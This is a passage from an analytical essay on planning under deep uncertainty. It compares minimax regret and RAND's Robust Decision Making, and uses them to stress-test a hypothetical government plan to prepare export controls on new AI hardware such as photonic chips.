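Anderson and Zachary (2022), *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, argue for minimax regret mainly because they think it makes little sense to choose a plan for a tiny improvement in one disastrous scenario if it does much worse in most others. They say public bodies like the rule because it gives planners a clear procedure, so firms that lose money from a decision have less reason to suspect favouritism. Britain's National Grid has used it to choose which network projects to start each year.

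*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on policy choice, reports that minimax is the approach theorists use most. It says that regret has no obvious concrete meaning, but suggests treating the worst regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. It also notes that researchers in this field usually assume the data come from the same conditions in which the policy will apply. Data from six decades of digital silicon may not satisfy that assumption.

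Caution can also mean holding off on the costly step. Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020), in *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, found that a firm invests less in capacity it can't get rid of when it is less sure of the probabilities. That uncertainty adds to the option value of waiting. The firm fears an investment that doesn't pay, whereas the government in the example has more to fear from a shift it failed to control.

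### Changing the answer without changing the facts

The regret of 21.5 for preparing depends on averaging over the monitor's successes and failures. If an analyst instead treats a missed shift as a separate state, preparing costs 100.5 in that state, while timely control would have cost 30. The worst regret for preparing is then 70.5, slightly more than for waiting. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 99% would not change that figure, because the monitor could still miss a shift.

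This averaging follows Abraham Wald, the statistician who extended decision theory to sample data in 1950. He judged a decision rule by its average result over repeated samples in each state, and Manski does the same. A monitor's warning is a kind of sample, so 21.5 is the standard figure. But to calculate it, the government needs the monitor's error rates, and advisers who disagree about the chance of a shift will probably disagree about those too. If the detection rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, the regret in a shift could be anywhere from 42.5 down to 7.5.

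The ranking can also change when someone adds a plan that nobody would choose. Suppose an industry group proposes government subsidies for exports of photonic chips. The group claims a gain of 15 units if no shift comes, and accepts that the plan would cost 120 if one does. The plan's worst regret is 90, so it ranks below both broad control and preparing. But the claimed gain adds 15 to the regret of every other plan if no shift comes. The worst regret of broad control rises from 10 to 25, while that of preparing stays at 21.5, so preparing becomes the best choice. Any claimed gain above 11.5 would have the same effect.

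Anderson and Zachary prove that any plan that is the cheapest in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. A firm could use this to manipulate a planner who is choosing between projects. In another of their examples, two projects have identical costs and don't affect each other. The rule selects both projects if the planner considers them separately, but only one if the planner considers them together. A government could likewise get different answers depending on whether it analyses photonic and neuromorphic chips together or separately.

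The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection about added options in 1954. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that ignoring irrelevant options is not a virtue in itself. He cares instead that the rule never picks a dominated plan, meaning one that does no better than some other plan in any state and worse in at least one. The rule does meet that standard, but this doesn't help much here because none of the three original plans is dominated, so the same defence would justify choosing any of them.

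A more practical safeguard follows from a set of axioms that Anderson and Zachary discuss. A new plan can't change the choice between the old ones unless it would be the best plan in some state. So officials who receive a late proposal need to check only whether it is supposed to give the best result in any state and, if so, whether that is credible. In the example, they would have to check the claimed gain of 15. Anderson and Zachary also consider comparing each plan with the median plan instead of the best one, which is harder to manipulate. But with only three plans, this favours any plan that comes second in both states, as preparing does here.

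Manski often recommends diversifying. If a planner can give one treatment to some patients and another to the rest, the minimax-regret choice is usually a mixture, because each possible mistake then affects fewer people. In the running example, a mixture of two-thirds broad control and one-third preparing would have a worst regret of about 7.2, compared with 10 for broad control alone. But this figure assumes that control can be divided as patients can. If a government controlled two-thirds of the new chips, buyers would turn to the remaining third, and the control might prevent much less than two-thirds of the harm.

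### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed RDM for cases in which people distrust each other's forecasts. They usually start from a proposed plan and ask what would make it fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a process with roughly these steps:

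1. The people involved agree on the plans to test, the goals, and what counts as failure.
2. They list the uncertain factors and give each one a range of plausible values.
3. Analysts run a computer model of each plan for hundreds or thousands of combinations of those values.
4. They search the results for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.
5. They repair the plan or replace it, run the model again, and compare what each version costs.

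One example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. In 2005 it wrote a 25-year plan to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water by 600%, without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

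The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. RAND had varied six factors, but only three explained the failures, and only when they occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced water imports more than expected. So people who disagreed about climate change could still agree on what would make the plan fail.

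RAND then tested a version with the same first steps, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. This version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency chose it and added some extra early investment in recycling and water storage, which reduced the number of failures to 25. A version with all the proposed early investments did even better, but would have been harder to carry out.

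Most of the improvement came from checking regularly and being ready to act, which suggests that preparing controls in advance could help. But the counts come from a computer model, not from what later happened in California. The agency also had a much easier job monitoring rainfall than a government would have monitoring foreign laboratories, which may hide their work.

### Adaptive pathways

An adaptive pathway sets out a sequence of actions in advance. Each action has signposts, observable signs that it may soon stop being enough, and a switching point, the latest time when moving to the next action would still work. For a hardware shift, a pathway might begin with monitoring and an unpublished draft rule, continue with a duty to report sales, and end with a licence requirement that expires if the hardware falls short of expectations.

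The switching points depend on how long each action takes. If volume production begins four or five years after a convincing laboratory demonstration, a government that wants an allied control would have to start work on it within about a year of the demonstration. BIS could wait three years or more to start on a rule that was American alone, and longer if it already had a draft.

Planning the sequence also shows which steps close off others. For example, publishing a draft could prompt stockpiling that weakens a later control on photonic production equipment.

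### Stress-testing the running example

The running example is simple enough to stress-test without a computer. The expected cost of preparing is

*k* + *p* × [*d* × (*B* + *h*) + (1 − *d*) × *L*] + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*,

where *k* is the cost of monitoring and drafting, *p* the chance of a shift, *d* the share of shifts caught in time, *B* the burden of a control, *h* the harm that remains after timely control, *L* the cost of acting late and *f* the false-alarm rate. With the original values and a 5% chance of a shift, this comes to 4, compared with 5 for waiting and 11 for broad control now.

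The table shows the effect of changing each factor separately, with the chance of a shift still at 5%. If only the detection rate, *d*, changes, preparing costs 6.45 − 3.5*d*, which is more than 5 when *d* is below about 41%. If only the cost of acting late, *L*, changes, preparing costs 2.5 + 0.015*L*, which is more than 11 when *L* is above about 567.

| Factor and original value | Preparing stops being the cheapest plan | Cheapest plan instead | Possible repair |
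|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts caught in time, 70% | Below about 41% | Waiting | Use earlier signals or speed up the rule |
| False-alarm rate, 10% | Above about 21% | Waiting | Require a second, independent signal |
| Harm left after timely control, 20 | Above about 49 | Waiting | Find a scarce input to control, or drop this hardware from the plan |
| Cost of monitoring and drafting, 0.5 | Above 1.5 | Waiting | Run a smaller programme and keep the draft private |
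| Cost of acting late, 100 | Below about 71 | Waiting | Rely more on ways to recover control later |
| Cost of acting late, 100 | Above about 567 | Broad control now | Improve detection or start some controls early |
| Burden of a control, 10 | Above about 18 | Waiting | Write a narrower rule |
| Burden of a control, 10 | Below about 2 | Broad control now | Adopt the light control immediately |

The 41% limit is the most worrying, because several ordinary problems could push detection below it. In the earlier example, a monitor without a draft rule led to timely control in only 28% of shifts. If a rival hid half of the shifts that the monitor would otherwise catch, the rate would fall to 35%. In either case the government should fix the problem or stop paying for the monitor.

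Nobody has measured the harm from a late response, so it could reach the 567 limit. Better detection would raise that limit. If the monitor caught 90% of shifts, broad control would lead to smaller losses only if the harm from acting late exceeded 1,640.

Some failures appear only when two factors change together, as in the water plan. Preparing still costs less than waiting if only the detection rate changes to 50% (a cost of 4.7) or only the false-alarm rate changes to 15% (about 4.5). If both change, preparing costs about 5.2, which is more than waiting.

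A slightly larger test combines three values for each of three factors, making 27 possible futures. The chance of a shift is 2%, 5% or 20%, the monitor catches 40%, 70% or 90% of shifts, and acting late costs 60, 100 or 500. Suppose a plan fails if its expected cost is more than 5 units above the cheapest plan's.

| Plan | Futures in which it is cheapest | Futures in which it fails | Largest gap from the cheapest plan |
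|---|---|---|---|
| Broad control now | 5 | 17 | 9.2 |
| Waiting | 10 | 11 | 86 |
| Preparing | 12 | 3 | 49.7 |

Preparing does acceptably in 24 of the 27 futures. In the three where it fails, acting late costs 500, the chance of a shift is at least 5%, and the monitor catches at most 70% of shifts. The worst of these has a 20% chance of a shift and 40% detection, and there preparing costs about 64 and broad control 14. Preparing also has the fewest failures if the limit is 1 unit instead of 5.

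The obvious fix is a better monitor, because preparing never fails in the futures with 90% detection. If that isn't possible, the government can track both hardware progress and how much harm a late response would do. It could then switch to broad control if the likely harm and the chance of a shift both became high enough. The signposts should therefore include changes in what rivals could do with the computing power, even changes unrelated to photonics.

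If we judge the plans by their largest gap, broad control wins again, with a largest gap of 9.2. The two methods favour different plans even when both use the same 27 futures and the same probabilities. Minimax regret protects against the worst mistake, while counting failures favours a plan that does acceptably in most futures. A government using RDM still has to choose between these standards. One that couldn't tolerate a gap of 49.7 would have good reason to choose broad control or insist on a better monitor.

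### Uses in AI governance

Most recent work applying these ideas to AI consists of proposals. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies plan carefully to prevent accidents but barely plan how to respond together if prevention fails. He recommends RDM's way of thinking and proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file if-then plans for a shared set of scenarios. The plans would then be checked for gaps and conflicts. He runs no model. He expects resistance because companies lose flexibility when they commit to a trigger. He also warns that false alarms make a trigger less credible and that missed warnings let harm build up.

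His proposal would suit a hardware shift quite well. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could each file a plan for what they would do if someone trained a large model on photonic chips, and find out beforehand whether their plans were compatible. Mengesha cites experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was. Allies that don't know when photonic chips will become dangerous could have the same problem.

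*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments prepare measures that would help in many futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. Governments would review their choices when events passed agreed signposts. The paper suggests RDM as one method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes using forecasts to organise scenarios, not as single best estimates. One of its suggested triggers is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues more generally for adaptive rules, borrowing from climate and environmental policy. None of the three papers tests a hardware control.

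RAND has completed exercises on advanced AI, but they were not RDM analyses. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a series in which participants, led by a simulated national security adviser, responded to a crisis that was also a sign of progress toward more powerful AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a second *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs of another scenario, a robot insurgency. Such exercises can show how people might argue under pressure, but each explores only one scenario, so they can't show which of several hundred futures would make a policy fail.

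*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn should set a firm limit and tighten or loosen it as the regulator's own beliefs change. This result supports a control with an adjustable threshold, though it comes from an abstract mathematical model. No published RDM analysis of controls on AI hardware seems to exist. The 27 futures above are not a substitute for one, because every cost in them is invented.

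### Do these methods only hide the disagreement?

Critics can fairly say that analysts still make judgments about probability when they choose the ranges. Counting all 27 futures equally gives the three probabilities of a shift the same weight, and their average is 9%. An analyst who considered a loss of 500 absurd would leave out nine futures, and preparing would then never fail. One who was sure the chance of a shift was 20% would keep only nine futures, and preparing and broad control would then each fail twice.

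Minimax regret has a more severe version of the same weakness. Anderson and Zachary show that if a planner sets *n* adjustable quantities, and the costs change smoothly enough, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A government choosing a single speed limit for optical chips could therefore study a hundred scenarios and get a result that depends on only two. Anderson and Zachary argue that planners often just replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. *Identification Design* (2025) proves a similar result about evidence. In a standard model of treatment choice, someone who controls what the decision maker can learn can make any action the minimax-regret choice, although this control is incomplete if the decision maker can mix actions.

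The best reply is that a published range is easier to challenge than a forecast, because anyone who thinks 500 is absurd can delete the futures that use it and see what changes. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions can undermine trust when everybody expects to be surprised. RAND reports that the method helped win support in the water case, even from people who doubted climate change. But RAND developed the method, so its account isn't an independent test.

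The results also depend on the model. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee would save money at almost any other level of compensation, according to Lempert and colleagues. RDM succeeded here, but the case also shows how much a result can depend on one assumption that nobody thinks to vary.

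All 27 futures in the hardware test use the same formula, in which a single shift either happens or doesn't. Trying more values in that formula can't produce a gradual move to hybrid chips, which would still need some digital parts. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing climate policies across different model structures. As its title indicates, guarding against errors in the model favoured faster cuts. Nobody seems to have built even two competing models of a hardware shift. And as Manski points out, decision theory covers only the possibilities the decision maker has listed, so it can't protect against a kind of chip that nobody has imagined.

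The hardest problem is that rivals react to the plan. Anderson and Zachary assume that decisions don't change the scenarios, and the regret table above rests on the same assumption. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a paper on policing money laundering, explains that guarantees of low regret usually assume an opponent who doesn't adapt. It measures regret over many rounds against the best fixed policy in hindsight. In its model, a regulator who commits to acting on early signals can deter the crime, because launderers can avoid producing those signals only by not laundering.

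Chip developers can also keep working and hide the results. If a published trigger led them to hide half of the shifts that the monitor would have caught, preparing would cost about 5.2 at a 5% chance of a shift, slightly more than waiting. An RDM analysis could include this by making the detection rate depend on what the government publishes, but someone would have to estimate how much the developers would hide.
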